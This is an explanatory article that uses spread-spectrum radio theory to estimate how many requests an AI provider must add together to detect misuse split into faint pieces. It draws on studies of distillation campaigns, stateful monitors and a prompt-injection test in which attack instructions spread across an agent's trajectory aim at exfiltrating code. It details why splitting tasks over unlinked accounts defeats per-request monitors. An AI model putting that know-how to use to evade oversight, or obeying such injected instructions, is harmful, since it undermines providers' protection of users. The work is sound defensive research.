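# Detecting misuse too faint to see in any single request: spread-spectrum processing gain as a model

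## Signals weaker than the noise, in radio and in requests to an AI service

Companies that sell access to large language models monitor their traffic for misuse, such as fraud, attacks on computer networks and attempts to copy the model. Much of this monitoring checks one request at a time with a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), and the service then answers or refuses. This works well when a single request reveals its purpose. But a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary, and the evidence of misuse in any one of them may then be smaller than the chance variation among innocent requests.

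Radio engineers have worked with signals weaker than the noise since about the mid-1950s. A navigation satellite's signal is far weaker than the noise in a phone's receiver when it arrives, and the phone recovers it by adding up thousands of faint pieces. The technique is called spread spectrum, and the improvement that comes from adding the pieces is called processing gain. Its arithmetic is simple, which makes it a useful model for estimating how many requests an AI provider must add up before misuse stands out, given the amount of evidence in each request. The model applies only in part, chiefly because a radio receiver has a key, set in advance, that specifies which pieces to add and how, and the provider usually lacks one.

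### Signal, noise and decibels

*GPS Receiver System Noise* (Langley, 1997) defines noise as any unwanted disturbance on top of a signal that tends to obscure its information. The most basic kind is thermal noise, a small voltage produced by the random motion of electrons in any conductor above absolute zero. The voltage averages zero but still carries power, in proportion to the temperature and to the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the receiver lets in. At room temperature, a band one megahertz wide holds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts of thermal noise. A signal from the Global Positioning System (GPS) delivers about 10⁻¹⁶ watts to the antenna, about one-fortieth as much.

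The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The noise floor is the level of everything that is not the signal. Because these ratios span many powers of ten, engineers state them in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio. Ten decibels is a factor of 10, twenty is a factor of 100, and three is close to a doubling. A negative figure means the signal is weaker than the noise. The unit dBW compares a power with one watt, so 10⁻¹⁶ watts is −160 dBW. Penn State's *The Legacy Signals and Power Spectral Density Diagrams* works through this conversion for GPS. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so a signal with ten times the amplitude is 20 dB stronger.

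### How a receiver adds up a spread signal

*Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein, 1982) defines a spread-spectrum signal as one that takes up more bandwidth than the message needs and is spread by a code independent of the message. The receiver uses a synchronized copy of that code to undo the spreading. GPS uses the direct-sequence form, which is short enough to work through by hand.

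Sender and receiver share a spreading code, a long sequence of plus and minus ones that looks random to anyone else. To send one bit of data, represented as plus or minus one, the sender multiplies it by each element of the code in turn and transmits the products in quick succession. Noise is added along the way. The receiver multiplies each arriving value by the matching code element and adds up the results. Multiplying by the same code element twice restores the original bit, so the signal's contributions to the sum all have that bit's sign. The noise is unrelated to the code and stays random.

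Take a code of 100 elements, a signal amplitude of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If *b* is the bit, *cᵢ* the code and *nᵢ* the noise, the receiver gets

rᵢ = 0.3·b·cᵢ + nᵢ

and computes

S = Σ cᵢrᵢ = 100 × 0.3·b + Σ cᵢnᵢ = 30·b + noise.

The hundred noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10. The noise has therefore grown only tenfold, while the signal has grown a hundredfold.

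The signal-to-noise power ratio in a single element is 0.3² to 1, or about −10.5 dB, and a receiver that guessed the bit from that element alone would be right about 62% of the time. Summing the 100 elements raises the ratio to 30 to 10 in amplitude, or 9 to 1 in power (+9.5 dB), and the receiver then gets about one bit in 740 wrong. The gain in power ratio is a factor of 100 (20 dB), which equals the number of elements. It also equals the ratio of spread to unspread bandwidth, because a sender who fits 100 elements into the time of one bit needs about 100 times the bandwidth.

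Summing with the wrong code does not recover the signal. The product of two unrelated codes is positive about as often as it is negative, so the hundred contributions of 0.3 mostly cancel. They leave a random remainder of about 3, which is too small to detect in noise of 10.

GPS does the same with a longer sum. The interface specification, *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), gives the basic civilian signal a code of 1,023 elements, repeated every millisecond, and a data rate of 50 bits per second. Each bit therefore spans 20 repetitions, or 20,460 elements, for a processing gain of 43 dB (ten times the base-10 logarithm of 20,460). Langley also arrives at 43 dB. He puts the weakest signal a user should expect at −160 dBW and the noise, in the roughly 2 MHz the signal occupies, at −141 dBW. So the signal starts 19 dB below the noise, about 80 times weaker, and ends about 24 dB above it, give or take 3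 dB depending on how one counts the bandwidth.

Other sources give slightly different signal powers. The specification guarantees −158.5 dBW, for a different reference antenna, and *An overview on Global Positioning Techniques for Harsh Environments* (Linty and Dovis, 2019) gives −158.1 dBW, with noise of around −140 dBW. By any of these figures, the signal is 17 to 19 dB below the noise. Real receivers lose a few decibels of the theoretical gain, and they can sum the signal only for a limited time.

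### What spreading does and does not buy

Spreading a signal does not help it against white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. Pickholtz and colleagues write that spreading "offers no help" in this case, because the error rate in their formula depends on the energy of the bit and the density of the noise, not on the length of the code. The textbook *Principles of Spread-Spectrum Communication Systems* reaches the same result by analyzing the receiver. It shows that a wider filter does not worsen reception if the filter is matched to the signal.

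In the small case, a hundred elements of amplitude 0.3 have a total energy of 100 × 0.09 = 9, the same as a single element of amplitude 3. Against noise of 1, that single element would give a ratio of 3 to 1, which the receiver of the spread signal also gets with its 30 to 10. Spreading the energy makes the signal faint in each element, but the receiver can recover that energy because it has the code.

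Spreading a signal helps protect it from jamming, because a jammer with limited power who does not know the code cannot target the signal. In an example from Pickholtz and colleagues, the jammer has nine times the energy of the data bit and the code has 200 elements, yet the receiver gets fewer than eight bits in a million wrong. Spreading also hides the signal from listeners without the code, because it is below the noise at every frequency. Pickholtz and colleagues define processing gain as an advantage for a receiver with a replica of the code, and they caution that it "must not be automatically extrapolated to anything else." Applying it to misuse detection is such an extrapolation, and the first difficulty is the need for a replica.

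### The monitor in the interceptor's place

In spread-spectrum radio, the sender chooses a code and spreads the signal with it. The intended receiver has a copy of the code and uses it to add up the pieces. An interceptor doesn't have the code and may not even know there is a signal to look for. About all an interceptor can do is measure whether the total power in the band exceeds what noise alone would produce, a much weaker method called energy detection.

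Someone who spreads misuse over many requests acts as both the transmitter and the intended receiver. They divide the task, send the requests and combine the answers, and only they know which answers belong together. The provider is in the interceptor's position, because it receives those requests mixed in with everyone else's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy the abilities of its model Claude by training other models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributed them to three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said were training their own models this way. The campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

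A radio interceptor receives a single waveform with every signal superimposed, but the provider has the advantage of being able to read each request separately and in full, along with its account, payment and network details. If all the misuse comes through one account, the provider also knows fairly well which requests to add up, so its position is closer to that of the intended receiver.

The missing code would also supply different information in the two cases. In radio, it supplies the sign of each element, and without the signs the signal cancels when the elements are summed. A misuse classifier, if it works at all, gives harmful requests higher scores on average than ordinary ones, so their contributions already have the same sign. The provider instead doesn't know which requests to sum, and mistakes in choosing them weaken the signal without cancelling it.

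Suppose that 10 out of 100 requests come from a misuser and that each of the 10 has its score raised by 0.3, while ordinary variation in the scores has a standard deviation of 1. Adding all 100 scores gives a signal of 3 against noise of 10. Adding only the misuser's 10 gives the same signal against noise of about 3.2. The other 90 requests add noise but no signal, an effect called dilution. Evidence that several requests or accounts serve one actor is called linkage. It is the closest thing a provider can have to a spreading code, and it is seldom complete.

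### Filters, scores and error rates

A classifier gives each request a number, called its score. Ideally, the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the request is under misuse than under ordinary use, because independent pieces of evidence multiply and their logarithms can be added, as the receiver adds its elements. In practice, the score is often a rating. For its baseline, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard monitor, a language model that rates suspiciousness from 0 to 1.

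A per-request filter compares each request's score with a threshold, acts on the result and keeps no record of earlier requests. Two figures measure how well it works. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary requests it wrongly flags. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random ordinary one, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

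A classifier with an AUC of 0.60 scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen ordinary one six times in ten. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary requests catches only about 2.5% of harmful ones. The classifier is therefore nearly useless as a filter, but its scores still provide some evidence, as does a radio element that gives the right bit 62% of the time.

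A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. Brown and colleagues' version starts from the same suspiciousness ratings. It converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, and uses this to group related conversations from any account into clusters. When the highest ratings in a cluster total more than a threshold, a second language model reads the collected conversations together. Several moderate ratings can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone.

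At modest false-positive rates, the group's standard monitor caught tasks divided among separate accounts only about a fifth as often as attacks held in a single conversation, and the group set out to close that gap. In simulated traffic, their stateful monitor caught the divided tasks about 30% earlier. That lead narrowed as they added more ordinary traffic, as expected from dilution.

Remembering past requests is not enough if the monitor examines each account separately. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted distillation campaigns of 50 accounts in logs of real chat traffic, with each account sending no more than a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts one by one caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual requests caught the most obvious campaigns in 86%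 to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. These conditions made detection easier because the planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of all monitored accounts. Where they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

False-positive rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different units. Brown and colleagues count the ordinary conversations in which the monitor refuses something. Khilar counts the campaign-free weeks in which the alarm goes off. *TwinGate* (2026), which presents another stateful defence, uses the share of harmless requests that the system flags. A one percent rate therefore means a different burden in each case for users and for the staff who review the flags.

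Providers already look for misuse across requests. The paper on *Clio* (2024), a system Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with Claude, includes a case of coordinated misuse that was "invisible at the individual conversation level." Anthropic has also described, on its Alignment Science Blog, summarizing summaries of interactions so that a reviewer can see harms that exist only in the aggregate, such as click farms. In November 2026 it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, the product looks for misuse spread over many requests from customers whose data Anthropic does not retain, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

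### Where the two fields correspond

| Radio | Monitoring an AI service | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The misuser, dividing the task | A sender keeps to an agreed code; a misuser can change habits at any time |
| Intended receiver | The misuser again, putting the answers together | There may be no written code at all, only a plan in someone's head |
| Interceptor | The provider's monitor | The provider reads each request separately and has account details |
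| Code element | One request | Elements are equally strong; a few requests may carry nearly all the evidence |
| Spreading code | Knowledge of which requests belong together | Linkage is partial, and mistakes dilute the signal instead of cancelling it |
| Energy of one bit | Total evidence in one harmful task | Dividing a task may destroy evidence; spreading a bit conserves its energy |
| Noise floor | Spread of scores from ordinary requests | Ordinary users act together, and their behaviour changes |
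| Processing gain | Improvement from adding the scores of linked requests | The full gain needs independent errors |

The row on energy matters because spreading a radio signal conserves its energy, but dividing a harmful task may not conserve the evidence of harm. A transmitter that spreads one strong element of amplitude 3 over 100 weak ones gives each an amplitude of 0.3, and a receiver with the code loses nothing. If dividing a task into 100 requests left only 0.03 of evidence in each, the sum would be 3 against noise of 10, too weak to detect even if the requests were perfectly linked. How fast the evidence falls as the pieces get smaller can't be derived from radio theory and has to be measured on real classifiers.

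The noise fits the radio model even less well, because the square-root rule behind processing gain assumes independent errors. Thermal noise nearly meets that assumption, but the scores of ordinary requests often do not. A security researcher's questions may look mildly suspicious every time, so adding up their scores makes the researcher look more guilty. If any two of 100 ordinary scores have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum rises from 10 to about 33, which is more than the signal of 30 from the worked case.

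Groups of users are correlated too. Khilar points to students who bring the same problems to the model before a homework deadline, and to company scripts that send templated requests from several accounts. In his tests, small groups of accounts running a standard mathematics benchmark set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. He concludes that a monitor can pick out a campaign only when the campaign looks more unusual than every innocent group active that week. The noise floor for this kind of monitor therefore depends on the provider's own customers, and the provider has to measure it among them.

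## Measuring the evidence in one request and how many must be added

A provider can estimate how many requests' scores it must add together to detect misuse if it knows the gap between its classifier's average scores for harmful and ordinary requests, relative to how much those scores vary. The estimate assumes that the provider knows which requests belong together and that their scores vary independently.

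### The evidence in one score

The ideal score for a request is known as its log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

LLR = log [ P(request | misuse) / P(request | ordinary use) ].

A log-likelihood ratio of zero means the request is equally likely under misuse and legitimate use, and a positive value favours misuse. *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021) proves that no other score computed from the same information has a higher AUC than this ratio, and calls the result folklore. A provider doesn't know the two probabilities, so it uses a classifier whose scores approximate the ratio.

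The quality of those scores comes down to one number, d′ (d-prime):

d′ = (average harmful score − average ordinary score) / standard deviation.

Suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width. If *x* is a request's score in standard deviations above the ordinary average, then

LLR = d′·x − d′²/2.

The score and the LLR therefore rank requests in the same order, and adding up either one works equally well. With a d′ of 0.36, a request that scores one standard deviation above the ordinary average is 1.34 times as likely under misuse as under ordinary use. The average harmful request has an LLR of 0.064, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07.

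### Converting AUC to d′

Developers usually report a classifier's AUC, and the conversion to d′ is short. Draw one harmful and one ordinary request at random and subtract the ordinary score from the harmful one. In units of the standard deviation, the difference averages d′. Its variance is 2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

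AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹, the normal quantile, reverses it. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the same proof and uses the formula to simulate classifiers with a chosen AUC.

The classifier's AUC of 0.60 comes from a misuse benchmark called BSD. Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253, which gives a d′ of about 0.36. An AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1.0.

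### Adding N requests

Add the scores of N requests from one user. If the user is misusing the service, the total is higher by N·d′ on average than an ordinary user's. The standard deviation of the total grows only to √N, as it did for the radio elements. Dividing the gap by it gives

d′ of the total = N·d′/√N = d′·√N.

The square of d′ corresponds to a signal-to-noise power ratio and grows in proportion to N. This growth is the processing gain of the radio case in different units.

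Equal weights are best only when every request carries the same amount of evidence. If request *i* has its own d′ᵢ, the best weight for its score is d′ᵢ, and the total's d′ is the square root of the sum of the d′ᵢ². TU Berlin's *Detection of Known Signals in AWGN* states the equivalent result for radio, that weighting by the known signal gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any weighted sum. For a signal of 1 followed by 2, in noise of 1, equal weights give a ratio of 3/√2, or 2.12, and weighting by the signal gives √5, or 2.24. The loss from equal weights is small here, but it grows when a few requests carry most of the evidence.

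The next step is to turn d′ into a detection rate. For bell curves of equal width, *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives

detection rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + d′).

Putting d′·√N in place of d′ and solving for N gives

N = [ (Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)) / d′ ]².

A provider might want to catch 90% of misusers while wrongly flagging only one ordinary account in a million. Services with millions of accounts need a rate that low to keep false alarms manageable. The two quantiles are 1.28 and −4.75, which are 6.03 apart. Dividing that distance by 0.358 gives 16.8, and squaring the result gives about 284 requests. If the provider can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, the distance shrinks to 3.61 and about 101 requests are enough.

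| AUC of one request | d′ | Requests for 90% detection at 1% false positives | Requests for 90% detection at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 0.51 | 0.035 | about 10,400 | about 29,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | about 410 | about 1,150 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | about 101 | about 284 |
| 0.76 | 1.0 | about 13 | about 37 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | about 4 | about 11 |

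The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of d′, so a classifier with twice the d′ needs a quarter as many. The number is much less sensitive to the false-positive rate. Cutting that rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, multiplies the number of requests by only 2.8.

A total with a high AUC can still miss most misusers when the false-positive rate must be very low. With 100 requests at a d′ of 0.36 each, the total has an AUC of 0.994, but at a false-positive rate of one in a million it catches only about 12% of misusers.

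The accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described had about 670 exchanges each. With that many exchanges, a per-request AUC of about 0.57 would be enough to catch 90% of such accounts at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that every exchange on the account belonged to the campaign and that the scores were independent.

### How real scores depart from the formula

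Real scores often violate the convenient assumption of bell curves with equal width. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the AUC as Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)) when the harmful scores have a standard deviation of σ and the ordinary ones a standard deviation of 1, where μ is the gap between the averages. Many combinations of μ and σ produce an AUC of 0.60, and they need different numbers of requests. If the harmful scores' standard deviation is twice that of the ordinary ones, about 167 requests are enough for 90% detection at one false alarm in a million. If it is half, the provider needs about 363. The conversion still yields a d′, but *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) shows that its unit is then an average of the two widths, while the false-positive rate depends only on the ordinary scores.

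Membership inference, the problem of determining whether a language model's training data included a given document, is a good test of the formula outside misuse detection. One document gives faint evidence, and a collection gives more. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to include in the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's released one, which was trained on otherwise identical data. Each document's score was how much more probable it was under the new model than under the released one.

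For new documents that the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767, which converts to a d′ of 1.03. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1% false positives would catch about 10% of the documents used in training, but it caught 3.8%. Averaging the scores of ten documents should have given an AUC of 0.989, but the measured AUC was 0.949. With 20 documents, it was 0.990.

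The square-root rule worked well in this test. Between 10 and 20 documents, the d′ implied by the AUC grew by a factor of 1.42, almost exactly √2. The error came from converting a single document's AUC to d′, which gave 1.03. The pooled results imply a d′ of about 0.73 per document, so anyone who planned with 1.03 would collect only half the documents they needed. The two values probably differ partly because the scores came from several kinds of text with different averages and spreads. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind, the share caught at 1% false positives rose from 3.8% to 16.5%.

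They also tried a weaker comparison, with a published version of the model from before this training stage. The AUC for one document was 0.603, very close to the value in the worked example. For ten documents combined, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.80, and the measured value was 0.77. Reaching 80% detection at a 5% false-positive rate took 87 matched pairs with this comparison and 13 with the stronger one.

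A shift that affects all the documents at once is a more serious problem. Papers from arXiv that the model had never seen also became more probable, by 0.042 in log-likelihood per token, because it had trained on many similar papers. Training on the paper itself added only 0.023. Adding more documents does not reduce the shift relative to the signal, because it has the same sign in each document and so grows in proportion to N, as the signal does. The team removed the shift by comparing each document with an unseen one from the same source. A misuse monitor would similarly need to measure ordinary scores among users who do similar work.

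Much fainter signals also add up, though less well than the formula predicts. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia 6.9B, an older open model, on arXiv papers. The AUC was 0.528 for a passage that fits in the model's context window, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers. At 2,048 tokens per passage, 500 papers contain about 3,500 passages, and combining their scores would give an AUC above 0.99 if the scores were independent. Passages from the same paper resemble each other, so their errors are probably correlated.

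A provider can check its own scores for the same kind of discrepancy by computing the AUC twice, once from d′ with the formula and once by counting pairs of actual scores. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) reports both figures for a program that compares medical photographs. If the two disagree, the provider should measure totals directly instead of trusting the table above.

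### The cost of not knowing the pattern

So far we have assumed that we know which direction of the score indicates misuse. A radio interceptor lacks the code that would supply the signs, so it uses an energy detector, which squares each sample before adding it. Squaring makes every contribution positive, but it also makes a weak signal much weaker.

Let the noise have a variance of 1 and let S be the signal-to-noise power ratio of one sample. A squared noise sample averages 1 and has a variance of 2. The signal raises that average by S. Over N samples the total rises by N·S, while its standard deviation is √(2N), so

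d′ of the total = S·√(N/2), and N = 2·(z/S)²,

where z is the distance between the two quantiles, 3.61 for 90% detection at 1% false positives. A receiver with the code adds the samples themselves. The signal's amplitude in each is √S, so

d′ of the total = √(N·S), and N = z²/S.

At −20 dB, S is 0.01. The receiver with the code needs 13.0/0.01, or about 1,300 samples. The energy detector needs 2 × 13.0/0.0001, or about 260,000, which is 200 times as many. At −30 dB, the figures are about 13,000 and 26 million. *A Simple Sequential Spectrum Sensing Scheme for Cognitive Radio* (Xin and Zhang, 2009) gives the corresponding formula for complex samples. Each complex sample holds two real values, so the required count is half as large, and it also grows with 1/S².

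A classifier trained on known misuse supplies the missing direction, so its operator can use whichever of these two curves requires fewer requests. A provider looking for an unfamiliar kind of misuse may not have such a classifier, and might instead measure how far requests depart from normal in any direction, for example by being unusually long or unusually short. If each request departs by 0.36 standard deviations, in a direction that varies unpredictably between requests, the energy formula gives about 1,600 requests at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 101 when the direction is known.

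The provider needs most of those extra requests because the direction changes from one request to the next. If the direction is unknown but the same in every request, the provider can add the scores as usual and raise an alarm when the total is unusually high or low. Splitting the 1% false-alarm rate between the two ends raises the number of requests needed only from 101 to about 116.

### How GPS receivers combine both methods

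A GPS receiver falls between these two extremes because it has the spreading code but not the data bits, which may reverse the signal's sign every 20 milliseconds. Within one bit, the receiver can add samples directly, which engineers call coherent integration. Across bits of unknown sign, it squares each partial sum and adds the squares, which is noncoherent integration.

According to Linty and Dovis, doubling the coherent integration time doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, a gain of 3 dB. Doubling the number of squared sums gains only about 1.5 dB, because it doubles the signal but raises the noise by a factor of √2. They call the difference the squaring loss.

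Adding directly for too long can be worse than squaring. If a bit reverses the sign halfway through a 10-millisecond sum, the two halves cancel and the receiver finds nothing. Receivers commonly guard against this by trying two consecutive 10-millisecond stretches. Since a bit lasts 20 milliseconds, at most one of the two can contain a reversal.

A detector can find a weak signal with far fewer samples if it adds samples together before squaring. In the example at −20 dB, suppose the sign stays constant for 100 samples at a time. Adding each block of 100 raises its signal-to-noise ratio to 0 dB, and squaring the sums then does little harm. The detector needs between 4,000 and 5,000 samples in total, which is three or four times as many as if it knew every sign, but far fewer than the 260,000 it would need if it squared every sample.

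A receiver can also learn the signs from a reference station that sends the data bits over a phone network. It then multiplies the signal by those bits to remove the sign changes and continues to add directly. Much of the satellite's message repeats, so the receiver can also predict parts of it. Trying every combination of bits works too, but the number of combinations doubles with each bit. All these methods require the right timing. In simulations that Linty and Dovis describe, a timing error of 10 milliseconds, half a bit, could cancel the signal completely, and in a weaker signal 7 milliseconds was enough.

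Besides data bits, two other effects limit how long a receiver can add a signal directly. Small frequency errors rotate the signal's phase over time, and its position in the code drifts, so the partial sums gradually stop reinforcing each other. *Coherent Combining and Long Coherent Integration for BOC Signal Acquisition* (Yang, Soloviev and colleagues, 2022) describes a receiver for weak signals under strong interference that corrects both effects and adds directly for up to a second. It resorts to squaring only when it can no longer keep the sums aligned.

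A provider could use the same order when measuring unusual behaviour without knowing its direction. It would first add the scores within each session, where a user's habits are likely to be stable, and then square only the session totals.

### A test with AI agents

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested whether adding up faint scores works for detecting prompt injection, a security problem close to misuse detection. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or a file. The scores therefore come from successive events in one agent's work, called a trajectory, rather than from a user account's requests. The monitor knows which events belong together, so the test does not cover linkage.

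The monitor gave each event the higher of two classifiers' scores. One classifier looked at short strings of characters, and the other compared the text's embedding with those of known attacks. Corll fixed both before the experiments and did not adjust them to the results. The monitor then summarized each trajectory by its peak and its persistence. The peak was the highest single score. The persistence was the highest point of a running total (a form of CUSUM) of how far each score exceeded the median ordinary score.

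The first experiment used 9 attack trajectories and 40 ordinary ones, with a total of 116 events. Scoring single events gave an AUC of 0.766. Scoring whole trajectories gave an AUC of 0.828 by peak and 0.858 by persistence. The improvement of 0.092 from single events to persistence had a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.155, so it is unlikely to be chance. The advantage of persistence over peak could easily be chance, since its interval ran from −0.033 to 0.100. Corll attributes this to the attacks being concentrated, with at least one event that stood out by itself.

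An AUC of 0.766 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.03, and the attack trajectories averaged three or four events. Summing that many independent scores would give an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93. The measured AUC of 0.858 is lower, but with nine attacks its interval ran from 0.719 to 0.961, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the square-root rule.

In the next experiment, Corll spread the attack across four mild instructions in each of several trajectories where an agent worked with code repositories. The attacker's aim was to have the agent send the code elsewhere. A separate language model checked that each inserted text contained an instruction tied to something the agent did. For comparison, Corll added the same number of harmless insertions to ordinary trajectories. To avoid a circular test, Corll gave the program that wrote the attacks no access to the classifiers that later scored them.

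Because the trajectories that Corll selected for attack looked more suspicious than the others even before the insertions, the main measure was the change in persistence that the insertions caused within each trajectory. Four attack trajectories qualified, and their persistence rose by 0.051, 0.033, 0.143 and 0.008. The median rise was 0.042, compared with 0.015 for six trajectories with harmless insertions. The attack had the larger rise in 17 of the 24 possible comparisons (an AUC of 0.708), but two of the harmless cases rose more than two of the attacks did. The change in the peak did not separate the two groups (an AUC of 0.417), so the effect came from accumulation and not from one conspicuous event.

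Corll then repeated the construction with a wider range of actions, such as downloading files, and added a shopping scenario. The classifiers gave nearly everything a score of about 0.42. The attack insertions scored from 0.39 to 0.43 and the harmless ones from about 0.42 to 0.45. Persistence did not change in any of the three qualifying attack trajectories, while the median rise for harmless insertions was 0.024. The AUC was 0.167. Corll also varied the threshold above which a score counts toward the running total and found no setting at which the attacks accumulated more than the harmless insertions. Corll concludes that accumulation is a "margin amplifier", meaning that it can enlarge a difference the classifier already detects but cannot create one.

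Corll warns against reading the positive result as a measured effect size. The repository experiment had four attack trajectories from only three independent tasks, and the benchmark contained just four tasks of that kind. Running four models on three tasks would produce twelve trajectories but not twelve independent tests, because the trajectories would share the structure of the same three tasks. Corll calls this pseudo-replication and considers it a general hazard in evaluations of AI agents. Even with perfect separation, three attack tasks against six harmless cases could not give a p-value below 0.012. The null result also comes from only three trajectories, but it agrees with the algebra, since adding up scores that have no gap between them cannot create one.

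### A go or no-go check

Before building a system to add up scores, a provider can measure whether the score of a single request carries any evidence of misuse. It can estimate d′ by scoring a set of requests from harmful tasks and a set from ordinary users doing similar work. The harmful requests should come from tasks already divided into smaller requests, because a d′ measured on undivided requests may be too high.

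The estimate of d′ needs a margin of error. With *n* independent requests of each kind, its standard error is about √(2/n) when d′ is small. With 100 of each, a measured d′ of 0.36 has a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.64. At one false alarm in a million, the number of requests that must be added could then be anywhere from about 90 to more than 5,000. With 1,000 of each, that range narrows to about 180 to 500.

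These figures hold only if the requests in the sample are independent, but a hundred requests that came from splitting up five tasks are closer to five observations than to a hundred. The provider should therefore compute the margin by resampling whole tasks and whole accounts. The evaluation of medical photographs resamples whole publications for the same reason, since images from one publication share the conditions in which they were taken.

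If the interval lies clearly above zero, the provider can calculate N and compare it with the number of requests a misuser is likely to send. When N is too large, a better classifier helps more than a longer history, because doubling d′ has the same effect as waiting for four times as many requests. Puerto and colleagues found that combining evidence across passages was worthwhile in their tests only when the AUC of a single passage exceeded 0.51. The formula has no sharp limit, but at an AUC of 0.51, N is already more than 10,000.

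If d′ is negative, harmful requests score lower on average than ordinary ones, so adding up the scores makes a misuser look more innocent with every request. If d′ is zero, d′·√N is zero for every N. The totals for misusers and ordinary users then have the same average, and collecting more requests doesn't help. Puerto and colleagues found nearly this result with GitHub code, where the AUC was 0.494 for a passage and 0.497 for a collection of 500 documents. A d′ of zero describes only one classifier, and a different classifier's scores may still separate the two groups using the same requests, but the provider has to find that classifier before adding up scores.

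## Deciding which requests belong together

The estimates so far assume that the provider adds up the right requests. A GPS receiver's code determines what it should add, but a provider has to infer the grouping from accounts, payments, timing and the text of the requests. It can mistakenly split one actor's requests among several groups or merge requests from unrelated actors.

### What a missed link costs

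The 284 requests in the worked example each have a d′ of 0.358. If they all come through one account, their total d′ is about 6.0, which is enough for 90% detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million. If they instead come through ten accounts that the provider can't connect, with about 28 requests each, each account's total d′ is only 0.358 × √28.4, or about 1.9. At the same false-positive rate, the monitor then has about a 0.2% chance of catching any given account and about a 2% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

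Linking some of the accounts recovers part of the loss:

| Accounts linked, out of ten | Requests added | d′ of the total | Detection at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 57 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 5 | 142 | 4.3 | 31% |
| 8 | 227 | 5.4 | 74% |
| 10 | 284 | 6.0 | 90% |

Wrong links weaken detection too. Merging in as many ordinary requests as harmful ones lowers d′ by a factor of √2, as much as missing half the accounts. Wrong links also become numerous in a large service, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects only one pair in a million would create 500,000 false links, an average of one per account. If the provider follows links from account to account, these false links start to join separate groups. With random coincidences at twice that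 rate, about 80% of all accounts would end up in a single group.

### Accounts, payments and other keys

A provider can group requests by several kinds of evidence, or keys, and each one both misses some links and creates false ones.

| Key | What it joins | What it misses | What it wrongly merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything under one login | One actor with several accounts | Shared logins, resold access, stolen credentials |
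| Organisation | Staff and software under one contract | Activity spread over several customers | Unrelated teams, or the end users of a customer's product |
| Payment | Accounts that share a card or bank account | Free accounts, and accounts with separate payment details | Families, agencies and companies that pay for many people |
| Device and network | Accounts on one machine or address | One actor on several machines or networks | Offices, universities and mobile networks |
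| Timing | Accounts that are active in the same bursts | Related requests far apart in time | People with the same deadline or work schedule |
| Content | Similar requests from any account | Pieces of one task that do not resemble each other | People with the same job or the same homework |

The simplest way to group requests is by account, but accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, almost 8,000 a day, but not how many belonged to the same people. Grouping by account can also combine requests from different people. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials. In such cases, the thief's requests are grouped with the legitimate owner's. An account used to resell access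 combines the requests of all its buyers.

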